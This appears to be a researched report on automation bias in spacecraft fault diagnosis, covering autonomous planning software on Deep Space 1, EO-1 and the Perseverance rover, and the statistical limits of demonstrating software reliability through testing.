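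- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer worked out fuel, timing and altitude.
- In the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, which had all of these tools, the computer also suggested a route at the start.

Layton and colleagues chose one of the four cases because the program handled it badly. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested an eastern route that avoided the forecast storms but ran between two severe ones. It treated the forecast as certain, although summer storms in Texas can grow and merge. One of the 10 pilots using the sketching version chose this route, compared with three using the on-request version and four using the automatic one.

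Those numbers are small. If the sketching and automatic versions were equally safe, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about three times in ten. The pilots' behaviour is more informative, because Layton and colleagues asked them to think aloud. Nine of the 10 pilots with the automatic version worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either other group. Some of them drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's suggestion without examining the weather around it as critically. At least one later said he would have preferred to go west.

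Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In another case, pilots with the sketching version had to zoom in and choose each leg of a route past a storm, so they saw how close one option came to the bad weather. Six of the 10 gave the storm more room. Nearly all the pilots with the other versions looked at the computer's route on a national map, where it appeared fine, and accepted it. The route was acceptable, but the program had removed the step that made pilots wonder whether the forecast might be wrong.

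Sketching routes by hand also had drawbacks. In a case where the wind favoured going north, four of the 10 sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. Of the 20 other pilots, 19 went north. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind map. On the Texas flight, one sketching pilot flew so far around the storms that he used 24 percent more fuel than necessary.

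Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians use an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device, and saw that the division of work mattered. The program asked for measurements and the technicians supplied them. When a case departed from what the designers had expected, technicians who had been forming their own idea of the fault could often correct the diagnosis, while those who had only carried out instructions had little basis for deciding what to do once the instructions stopped making sense.

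### Over-reliance, lost skill and missing evidence

A person may accept a wrong diagnosis because they are able to judge it but fail to do so, because they have lost the skill to judge it, or because they lack the information that would show it is wrong. These problems require different remedies.

These experiments mainly measure over-reliance on the aid, because students working without it made few of the same errors. In the life-support experiment, 13 of the 14 unaided students correctly diagnosed the fault that misled 18 of the aided students. Both groups had the same training and could open the same readings, so neither ignorance nor missing data can explain most of the errors. In Skitka's experiment, unaided students noticed 97 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce.

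These experiments are much too short to measure loss of skill. Manzey and colleagues' students used the aid for two hours. Afterwards they had slight trouble with the oxygen controls, which may show how quickly people get out of practice, but not what happens to a crew that has left diagnosis to a computer for a year. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people on an earlier life-support simulation and tested 17 of them again after eight months without practice. They did not find the general decline they expected, but when faults were complex, people gave more attention to the main control task and less to their other duties.

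That is mildly reassuring, though eight people did not take the second test and might have done worse. Eight months is also less than a third of a 900-day trip to Mars. The participants did not practice the task between tests, so the result is better evidence about forgetting than about the habits people might develop by approving a computer's diagnoses every day.

Missing evidence is the hardest of the three problems to study in these simulators, because the experimenters made sure that the error could be found from the readings. On a spacecraft, that may not be possible. When two pressure sensors on the same tank disagree, as in the Shuttle example, the crew cannot tell which is broken just by checking carefully. Astronauts may also lack data that specialists in Houston can see. A crew could therefore check everything on board and still approve a false diagnosis, and training them to be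 less trusting would only make them hesitate over correct diagnoses as well.

### Would flight controllers do better?

The students had hours of training at most, while flight controllers have years. They also had little to lose, and some were taking part for course credit. It would be a mistake to apply their 43 or 65 percent directly to Mission Control. But the airline pilots showed that experience alone does not remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias among experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals.

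The share of participants who followed a false diagnosis varied widely, even within one laboratory. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21 percent in one earlier experiment with a similar life-support task and 75 percent in another. The rate among controllers would depend on the fault, the display and the time available, so an agency would have to measure it on its own system.

Controllers probably have more time than the students, who had to act within seconds or minutes while doing other tasks. After the Space Station's ammonia alarm in 2015, controllers had hours to confirm that it was false, because the crew had already moved to the Russian segment. They would not have that much time during a lunar landing.

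The rarity of failures may have the opposite effect. The life-support aid was wrong after 18 correct diagnoses, and Skitka's was wrong 12 times in about an hour. A good program in a control room might be right for years before its first error. Onnasch and Wickens note that a long run without failure can make people rely on a system too much. But in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that a failure affected them more strongly than a period of good performance did. A session of a few hours cannot show how someone will respond to the first false diagnosis in five years.

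Skitka also tested whether a second person would reduce these errors, comparing 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The pairs missed just as many events and obeyed just as many false instructions. However, the second student was also doing multiplication problems, so the experiment does not closely resemble a flight control team, where a back-room specialist may have only one subsystem to examine.

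### What helps people catch a bad diagnosis

Telling people to check an aid's instructions is the easiest remedy, but it does little. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka told some students that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the groups obeyed 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six false instructions, respectively. Only the explanation made a reliable difference, and it did not affect how many events they missed. Displaying "Verify" beside every instruction did not help.

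Practising with a faulty aid helps people more with the kind of failure they practised than with other kinds. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the rest that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more carefully and missed fewer faults later, but they were just as likely to follow a false diagnosis. This makes sense, because people who experience missed alarms learn to check the gauges when the aid reports nothing, but get no reason to doubt the diagnoses it does give. Chancey and Yamani (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, start from the same distinction between relying on an aid's silence and acting on its alarms. Their 68 participants tried to avoid drone collisions using an aid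 prone either to misses or to false alarms. A simulator for flight controllers should therefore include confident wrong diagnoses as well as faults that the program fails to report.

Another remedy is to show people the evidence. In *Display integration enhances information sampling and decision making in automated fault management*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and Parasuraman (2002) found that people looked up information and made decisions better when the simulator's display grouped related readings. *Operator Performance Evaluation of Fault Management Interfaces for Next-Generation Spacecraft* describes NASA's trial of two display designs for its own spacecraft. The designs had different amounts of automation and were meant for cockpits where electronic checklists replace paper ones and software could diagnose the root cause of a fault.

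But displaying the right readings isn't always enough. The 11 students who opened all of them still followed the aid. It would probably help more to show the readings the diagnosis predicts next to the measured ones. If the program diagnoses a blocked valve, the screen could show "expected flow: 0, measured flow: 40", so the operator doesn't have to remember what readings a blocked valve should produce.

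Rejecting the advice should also be easy. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. The task is very different from diagnosing a spacecraft, but the finding plausibly applies there too, because a controller who can approve a diagnosis with one key but must write a report to reject it has a reason to approve it.

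Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that pilots might then focus on the displayed routes and overlook a better one. A diagnostic program could similarly list two or three possible faults, with the readings for and against each.

A bigger change is to have the person propose a diagnosis or plan first, after which the program points out any problems with it. Layton's sketching version went partway, since the computer calculated the consequences of a route the pilot had drawn, and only one of those 10 pilots chose the dangerous route. This is weak support because the numbers are small and the program never pointed out problems. The arrangement also takes longer, which rules it out when a thruster sticks open during a landing.

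It would have suited SOHO, whose controllers had time to reconsider their wrong diagnosis. But a program checking their plan would have needed a rule about the gyroscope that was not spinning. Without that rule it would not have flagged the plan, and the team might have taken the lack of a warning to mean the plan was sound, much as Skitka's students assumed nothing was wrong when their aid gave no alert.

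## Spacecraft software that plans and acts without approval

The pilots and students in these experiments could reject the computer's advice. Since 1999, NASA has also flown software that makes its own plans and carries them out before anyone on Earth has seen them. If AI in critical space operations were fit only to advise, we would expect these missions to have gone badly.

### Two days on Deep Space 1

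The Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA built to try out new technology. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, described its three parts before the launch:

- The planner turned goals into a schedule that kept within the spacecraft's resources.
- The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and checked that they had worked.
- The diagnosis program used a model of the spacecraft to infer the state of the hardware, and suggested repairs.

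Suppose the goal is to photograph an asteroid. The planner must schedule the picture for when the spacecraft is already keeping its camera pointed at the target. If the camera does not switch on, the diagnosis program may infer that a power switch has failed to respond and suggest trying it again. If no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a stable standby state and requests a new plan that accounts for the broken camera. Together, the three parts do all of a flight controller's main jobs, from monitoring to fault management.

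The usual alternative was to prepare for one emergency at a time. Cassini, a probe launched in 1997, could not wait for help from Earth while it braked into orbit around Saturn, so its engineers wrote a sequence for that one manoeuvre. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the backup engine, work out how much braking remained and restart the sequence. Pell and colleagues thought this solved Cassini's problem, but engineers would have to repeat much of the work for any other manoeuvre or spacecraft. In a 1995 simulation of the same arrival at Saturn, a prototype of the Remote Agent made new plans after many kinds of failure, including some accidental errors in the simulator, and still reached orbit in time.

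Pell and colleagues had expected the Remote Agent experiment to last one week, but it ran for two periods totalling about 48 hours, according to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022). The software planned engineering work such as optical navigation, in which a spacecraft works out its position from pictures. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that the flight demonstrated important capabilities but exposed an execution problem that people on the ground had to deal with.

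A timing fault that had escaped testing caused this problem. The executive ran many activities in parallel, and one activity often had to wait for a signal from another. In a typical fault of this kind, an activity checks for a signal, finds none, and starts waiting just as the signal arrives. It misses the signal and keeps waiting, and so does anything that depends on it. Testers can easily miss such a fault because the same test passes if run a fraction of a second earlier or later.

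This was an ordinary programming error, not a flaw in the planner's reasoning or the diagnosis program's model. It therefore supports the worry about undemonstrated reliability more than the worry about brittleness. The Remote Agent is still the closest to a full counterexample to the rule that AI should only advise, because it could act on its own diagnoses, but its record covers only two days.

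### More than a decade on an Earth satellite

The Autonomous Sciencecraft, which flew on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite, has a much longer record. It began as a six-month demonstration, but Gaines and colleagues report that it became the satellite's main operations system and flew for over a dozen years. Its planner, CASPER, kept revising the schedule as the satellite's condition and goals changed. For example, if an image showed an erupting volcano, the software could drop a less urgent observation to photograph the volcano again.

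Gaines and colleagues describe the software as very reliable, although it did have anomalies. But some of these researchers had helped develop it, and "very reliable" does not specify how often it failed. The satellite managers' decision to keep using the software after the six months is more persuasive, because they could have gone back to ordinary operations.

The stakes were fairly low, since a poor choice of target usually wastes one image. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) lists two later flights of onboard planners, both on small satellites: IPEX for 14 months in 2013 and 2014, and ASTERIA for about two weeks in September 2019. The paper classes both as technology demonstrations. None of these spacecraft was nearly as complex or valuable as a Mars rover.

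### What cautious estimates cost on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operates the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021. For more than two years, the rover followed a master sequence, a list of instructions that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Operators sent instructions for one or more sols at a time (a sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes).

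An activity that ran long could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. Operators therefore reserved enough time to keep this to fewer than one plan in 100. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the older rover Curiosity, which found that activities used on average 28 percent less time than operators had allowed. At that rate, an activity with an hour reserved would finish after about 43 minutes, and the rover would sit awake for the other 17.

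Waiting also wastes energy, because Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, even when idle. So by protecting the schedule from overruns, the operators left less energy in the battery for science.

### How the Onboard Planner fills a sol

JPL wrote the Onboard Planner to recover some of that time and energy. Scientists and engineers still decide what the rover should do. They give each activity a priority, a range of permitted times and any conditions, such as "take this picture only after the drive has finished". The planner schedules each activity within those limits.

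The planner starts with the highest-priority activity and looks for a time that satisfies all the conditions. Then it checks whether the rover can be awake, warm enough and sufficiently charged. If everything fits, the planner schedules the activity and goes on to the next one. It never backtracks, so it doesn't move or delete an activity to make room for a later one.

A planner that cannot backtrack can produce a worse schedule than a person would. Suppose a two-hour drive may take place at any time between 11:00 and 15:00, and a half-hour observation has to happen between 11:00 and 12:00 with the rover parked. If the drive has the higher priority and the planner puts it at 11:00, the observation no longer fits and the planner leaves it out. A planner that could backtrack would move the drive to 11:30 and do both. Perseverance's operators have to foresee such conflicts and set the priorities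 or permitted times accordingly.

JPL's engineers accepted this weakness mainly because the rover's computer is slow. Reich and Chien say a modern phone has 50 times its computing power, and the planner has to share the rover's computer with software that keeps the rover safe. Without backtracking, the planner normally finishes within an estimated 30 seconds.

It builds a new schedule when any of these things happens:

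- A new plan from Earth takes effect.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, stops partway or cannot start.
- An activity finishes earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

In flight, the planner has run between 5 and 55 times per sol. A separate limit stops it from running so often that other software gets no time on the computer.

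A simpler program handles small changes. It checks once a second whether the next activity can start. If a drive ends ten minutes early, it can move the next photograph forward without calculating a new schedule. If a cold camera delays the photograph too long, the program cancels that start time and the planner looks for another.

### Heating and sleep

Heating was one of the hardest parts to get right. The rover has to warm its motors and some instruments before using them, which takes longer in the morning cold. Two activities that use the same motors can share the heating if they run close together, so moving one changes the energy the other needs. The planner treats temperature as constant within each 10-minute interval to keep the calculation manageable.

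The planner also decides when the rover sleeps. If the morning's work finishes early, it can put the rover to sleep sooner and save energy for later sols. This sometimes saves so much energy that the rover has to stay awake to use up the excess. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) explains that the battery charges while the rover sleeps, and that the planner keeps the computer on to stop the battery from charging past its limit. The planner is following its instructions correctly, but this wastes some of the saved energy. Engineers responded by improving the models they used on the ground and giving the rover more optional work.

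Flexible timing did not suit some equipment. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic chemicals, has a narrow range of acceptable temperatures, so its heating can vary little. Switching the heater for the sample-handling arm off and on puts extra load on the arm, so operators have to force the rover to stay awake through several activities. In both cases, engineers restricted the planner instead of trying to make it handle the exception.

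### Seven years from first work to control

JPL began developing the planner and its ground tools in 2016. One of the project aims Waldram lists was to start using the system within 90 days of landing, but this took more than two and a half years.

The test campaign began in October 2021, when the rover was already working on Mars. Engineers could not test every possible case, because each new schedule depends on temperatures, battery charge and how long earlier activities took, and each run of the planner creates more possible futures. They therefore tested individual abilities. In one test, they made an activity fail on purpose. The planner correctly dropped an activity that depended on it and still carried out the later activities that could run without it.

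The delay helped greatly because engineers could take plans from hundreds of real sols and rerun them in simulation with the planner in control. They dropped a planned programme of formal randomised tests because they had this record. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had taken over at landing.

The campaign completed 182 test cases and led to 59 problem reports. Several of the most serious problems concerned heating. Engineers fixed some in the software and handled others with new flight rules for the operators.

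Parts of the planner's design also made it easier to analyse. An early version searched for the right moment to start heating, but the search might not finish. Engineers replaced it with a table of heating times, then showed that every part of the scheduling calculation finishes within a limited number of steps. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, calls this a proof of termination but lists it among the project's informal methods. It guarantees that the planner will eventually produce a schedule, but that schedule may be poor, or even unsafe if the heating table is wrong.

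Between May and July 2023, JPL tried the planner on Mars in three steps:

- It controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved nothing.
- It handled sleep, heating and contact with Earth, again with dummy activities.
- It ran a whole sol of real engineering and science.

After a rehearsal in August with a nearly identical rover on Earth, the planner took control on 5 October 2023. At first it could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order. By May 2024, according to JPL, the planner had all the abilities the mission team wanted, including reordering activities and adding optional ones. Engineers left several finished features switched off because they were not useful enough to justify testing, including one that would have let the planner choose between a short and a long version of the same activity.

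### 656 sols in control

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. Chien reports 10,688 runs of the scheduler and 11,864 completed activities, including 17.4 kilometres of driving and the collection of eight rock cores. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports over 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025.

No anomaly has forced the mission to return to the old method, though operators went back to it for a software update and for conjunction, when the Sun disrupts contact with Mars. Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The 25 include problems with the ground software, many of which people caught before anything reached the rover. Six reports concerned failed activities, and flaws in the heating information accounted for more than half of these.

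People who built or run the planner supplied all these figures. They had good reason to present it favourably, but an overheated motor or a drained battery would be hard to hide from several hundred colleagues. A more serious limitation is that "no return to the old method" is a low standard, because the planner could make many poor decisions without causing an anomaly big enough for the mission to stop using it.

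The planner's benefits are clearest in the extra work it lets the rover do. Operators can now mark an activity as optional, so that it runs only if there is enough time and energy. An informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that 96 percent of these activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a later paper found the planner had raised scientific productivity by more than 10 percent. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) also says that idle time has fallen significantly. These results explain why the mission wanted the planner, though they don't measure its safety.

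The planner was also in control when Perseverance collected a sample from a rock called Cheyava Falls, which contains possible signs of ancient life. As in the rest of its record, the software decided when to do work that people had chosen. If a drill stops partway through a hole, the planner can drop the activities that needed the sample and use the time for something else, but it does not determine why the drill stopped.

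Nobody approves the planner's revised schedules, and Mars is many light-minutes away, so nobody could stop a bad one in time. Its record over 656 sols is enough to refute a general rule that AI in critical operations must only advise, though statistical analysis is needed to determine how low a failure rate that record can establish. The planner searches for a schedule instead of applying specialists' rules, so it is not an expert system in the strict sense, and its record is weaker evidence about programs like MYCIN.

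### Finding a way across the surface

Perseverance has more freedom when it drives. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that the rover's navigation software chooses a path in two stages and checks it for collisions, leaving extra room in case the wheels slip. People choose the destination and mark areas the rover must not enter.

Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that the Perseverance rover had done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously by December 2025. Their breakdown of about 42 kilometres suggests a lower figure, 75 percent, for the most demanding kind of autonomous driving, in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself. For another 23 percent, it followed a path from Earth without using its own map of hazards. Perseverance had passed 45 kilometres by 11 October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record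 for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

The same drives also provide an unusually clear measure of brittleness. Perseverance works out how far it has moved by tracking features such as stones from one picture to the next. This succeeds 99.83 percent of the time. In late 2024, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that there was little to track. That stretch made up less than 0.2 percent of the distance driven by December 2025 but accounted for 34 failures, or 42 percent of the total.

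The tracking failures did no harm, because the software detected them and stopped the drive on two separate sols. For the next attempt, people turned off the usual protection and required the tracking to succeed only once every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was firm. The software could detect the failures, but nobody had given it the information it needed to determine that continuing was safe.

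People on Earth do nearly all the work of freeing a badly stuck rover. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) describes how the rover Opportunity sank into a sand ripple in 2005 and needed 39 sols of analysis and commands from Earth to get out. It concludes that current onboard software cannot recover from such events. It also notes that people on Earth check Perseverance's arm movements for collisions before the rover carries them out.

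The amount people delegate therefore varies widely within one rover. The last column below is partly a judgement about what a mistake usually causes.

| Task | What the rover decides | What people decide | If the software gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | When to work, heat and sleep | Activities, priorities and limits | The rover may lose an activity or waste energy |
| Driving | The path around obstacles | The destination and forbidden areas | The rover usually stops, but could get stuck |
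| Choosing rocks for a laser instrument | Which rock best fits the scientists' preferences | The preferences | The rover measures a dull rock |
| Measuring a rock with X-rays | Which spots to measure for longer | What makes a spot interesting | The rover spends time on the wrong spot |
| Moving the arm | Little beyond carrying out the commands | The movement, after a collision check on Earth | The arm could hit the rock or the rover |
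| Getting out of deep sand | Almost nothing | The whole recovery | The rover could sink further |

People delegate some dangerous decisions to spacecraft software. They let the rover drive itself, even though getting stuck could end the mission, because it can usually detect trouble and stop, and because long drives would be impossible if people had to approve every few metres.

### Why operators accepted it

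The Onboard Planner has a narrow operating envelope, meaning the conditions under which a system may act and the actions it may take. It can move a photograph from 14:00 to 13:20 if its instructions permit both times, but it cannot decide to photograph something else. Waldram describes telling the mission's scientists that the planner changed only the timing and that they still controlled the content. This partly answers the worry about responsibility, because a person has still chosen everything the rover does.

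The planner can also do only limited damage. Fault protection runs separately, and engineers tested how the two interact. The planner leaves out anything it cannot fit in. Operators could still go back to the master sequence, as they did for conjunction.

A rover can also stop safely, an advantage that software alone cannot provide. As long as Perseverance stays warm and charged, it can wait in place until morning. Lewis and Hitomi had to keep controlling their rotation even in safe mode, and both were lost when that control failed. Cassini had no safe way to pause while braking into orbit, but its designers automated the response to an engine failure anyway because nobody on Earth could have helped in time. A safe fallback makes delegation easier to accept, but agencies will sometimes delegate without one when the alternative is certain failure.

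Persuading people also took a lot of work. More than 150 staff took a training course before the planner took control, and a specialist in the new system joined the operations team for about six months. The planner's benefit was also growing, because the rover's nuclear power source produces less electricity every year. The mission might reasonably have rejected even a safe planner if it had saved only a few minutes a week.

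Nobody has removed these conditions one at a time, so we can't say which mattered most. The limits on the planner's authority seem more important than the proof of termination, since a program can finish on time with a disastrous answer. The conditions reduce the harm the software can do when something unexpected happens, but none of them makes it better at handling the unexpected, which is left to people.

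This also explains why the systems that have run longest are those with the least to work out. The Remote Agent could diagnose faults and act on its conclusions, but it flew for two days. The Onboard Planner has run for years without needing to diagnose anything. Its success strongly supports letting software handle scheduling alone, but only weakly supports letting it repair a cooling loop.

### Avoiding other satellites

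Collision avoidance for satellites is a similar case. Software predicts the paths of two objects and calculates the chance that they will collide. If the chance is above a limit set by people, the satellite fires its thrusters briefly to increase the distance. SpaceX lets its Starlink internet satellites do this automatically. It would need a large staff to approve every manoeuvre for thousands of satellites, so cost alone could explain the choice.

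The software again works within narrow limits, and an unnecessary manoeuvre usually uses only a little propellant. But failing to avoid a collision could destroy both satellites and scatter debris that threatens others, a much more serious outcome than a lost photograph on Mars. The calculation also depends on good tracking data. DART's collision-avoidance function failed because its position data were wrong. The other satellite may also move. If both operators' software commands a climb, the manoeuvres can cancel out, so operators need to agree beforehand which one gives way.

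### A mission without commands

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to go much further with a 2027 mission that would operate without commands from the ground. Perseverance's operators send a new plan every sol or two and can change the rules after a bad drive, as they did on the featureless ground. AstroForge's spacecraft would have to operate without either.

If controllers could still step in during an emergency, the mission would resemble the Onboard Planner with a much longer interval between instructions. Otherwise, it would be closer to DART, whose controllers had no way to intervene. A company can accept that risk more easily than a space agency with a crew on board, because the company stands to lose mainly its own spacecraft.

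## How much evidence unattended reliability requires

Before a company sends a spacecraft beyond the reach of commands, it has to decide how far to trust the software. The most direct evidence is a long run without a failure. This puts an upper limit on the software's failure rate, but a looser one than most people would guess.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). After a clean run, engineers can rule out any rate so high that the run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The boundary is the rate at which:

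e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T, or about 3 / T

If a program runs for T hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/T. After 1,000 hours, that is three failures per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. The program may be far more reliable than that, but 1,000 hours is too short a test to show it. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a failure, which is 342 years on one system. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

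Chien reports that the Onboard Planner on the Perseverance rover was in control for 656 sols without an anomaly that forced the mission back to its old method. Dividing 656 by three gives 219, so the data are still consistent with one such event about every 219 sols. At that rate, a 900-day trip would have about four such events.

The bound depends on what engineers count. The planner also ran 10,688 times without causing a forced return, which limits the rate to about one in 3,600 runs. This much smaller rate describes the same record, and a rover that runs its planner 16 times a sol would complete 3,600 runs in about 220 sols.

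This measure leaves out smaller anomalies and needlessly dropped observations. The 656 sols were also split across 384 plans, so people sent new instructions every 1.7 sols on average and could correct for anything odd in the last plan. The record is good evidence about a planner that people attend to every day or two, but much weaker evidence about one left alone for a month.

### A million years of testing

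In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took the kind of target that aircraft builders face. A flight-control program may have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, so it would have to run for about 10 billion hours between failures. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for just one failure:

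| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how reliability would improve as programmers fixed bugs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first bug was fixed, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

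Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain are rare and hard to find. In their data from a command-and-control system, nearly 12 times as much testing brought less than a fourfold increase in the average time between failures. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

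They prefer to calculate the chance of future success directly. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it runs for a further time t after a period T without failure is T / (T + t). By this formula, the planner had an even chance of completing another 656 sols without a forced return. Its operators had earlier evidence from simulations and rehearsals, so they could reasonably expect better.

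Neither paper argues that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini point out that telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned this only after installing and operating very many switches. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that scientists can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability.

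A spacecraft operator may not need to meet the aircraft target. An agency might accept a one-in-100 chance that faulty software would cause a disaster on a 900-day Mars trip, since so much else could go wrong. To support that claim from flight experience alone, it would need about 300 trips without such a disaster, or 739 years of flight. That is far less evidence than the aircraft target requires, but still more than one ship could gather in flight.

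### More copies and faster tests

A large fleet shortens the wait, since a thousand identical satellites together run for 3 million hours in 125 days. If none fails in that time, the operator can claim fewer than one failure per million satellite-hours, at least for those satellites doing that job. Operators of mega-constellations can therefore collect a kind of evidence that the builder of a single Mars ship cannot get.

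Running more copies for less time can replace a longer test only if the failure rate is constant, because short runs reveal faults that strike at random but miss those that take a long time to develop. If a counter in the software overflows after 400 days and shuts down the computer, a thousand satellites could run perfectly for 125 days and all fail on day 400. A fleet's record in low Earth orbit is also weak evidence about a ship whose signals to and from Earth take 20 minutes each way.

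Simulation can deal with the time problem. If 100 computers each simulated a Mars trip at 100 times normal speed, they would simulate 739 years of flight in 27 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible since their first paper. They say the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides whether each answer was right. They also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit, saying it depends on the system and the available evidence.

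The losses of Lewis and DART show why that doubt is serious. In both cases the simulation left out the error that later caused trouble, so a million more runs would have increased confidence without exposing the fault.

The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on how often a program has to act. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a program that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing. A program that acted only once a day would need 1.3 years, if each test still took a tenth of a second. A diagnosis program is closer to the second kind, because it does its critical work only when something breaks. To show that it misdiagnoses no more than one fault in 1,000, engineers would need to see it diagnose about 3,000 faults without an error.

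Real missions supply far too few faults for the test. The Space Station had about one urgent failure a year in its own systems, so the engineers would have to invent nearly all of the 3,000 faults. They could easily generate thousands of variations on a leaking tank, but the test would still include only faults that somebody had thought of. A perfect score would show that the program was reliable on those. The strongest reason to doubt an expert system is how it behaves on faults nobody anticipated, and the test would not measure that.

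### Three versions with the same blind spot

Engineers protect against hardware failures by running three computers and using the majority output. They can apply the same idea to software by having three teams write separate versions of a program. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Engineers could then test each version to a modest level and claim a much lower failure rate for the three together.

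Butler and Finelli mainly object that nobody can show that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They describe the best-known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's version fail is more likely to make another's fail too.

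Long tests can miss the tendency of different software versions to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they do so once in 10 million. A 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might claim the system was 1,000 times more reliable than it was.

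### What proof can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do. If engineers prove that a program never opens two particular valves together, they don't need 342 years of testing to check for that failure. Proof is therefore the best answer to the argument that testing would take too long, but it applies only to the property that engineers have stated.

A proof may cover the wrong property, or its mathematical description may leave out something in the real machine. Even if someone proved that the Shuttle's two thruster rules always produce their written conclusion, the program would still call a healthy jet broken when its readings came from different seconds. Littlewood and Strigini add that proofs can contain mistakes. In 2011 they reported that proof tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned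 out to be false.

Engineers also have to plan for proof from the start. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal methods are practical only if the system's design suits them. A small set of rules with a few yes-or-no conditions is a good candidate. Neural networks are much harder to verify, and ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) still described the problem as active research, difficult even for shallow networks and sometimes more demanding than training.

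Proof could be more useful for expert systems than the 1993 papers suggest. An expert system's rules are already written in logical form, and it can have only a few commands that could do serious harm. Proving that it can never close the last working oxygen supply would be valuable even if nobody could prove its diagnoses correct.

### Experience and safety cases

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may have used the same methods before, built similar products or kept most of an older design. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much a team's past success should count. If all of its n previous products met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1-in-12 chance of not meeting the requirement.

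Spacecraft teams seldom have ten comparable products, and no one has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A planner's record on one rover is useful evidence about the planner for the next, but it is hard to say whether it should count half as much as evidence from the new planner itself, or a tenth as much.

A safety case uses these kinds of evidence to support each step of a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers begin with an explicit claim, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An engineer could try to prove or test the claim that "the software never vents the cabin unless both pressure sensors agree," whereas "the software is reliable" is too vague.

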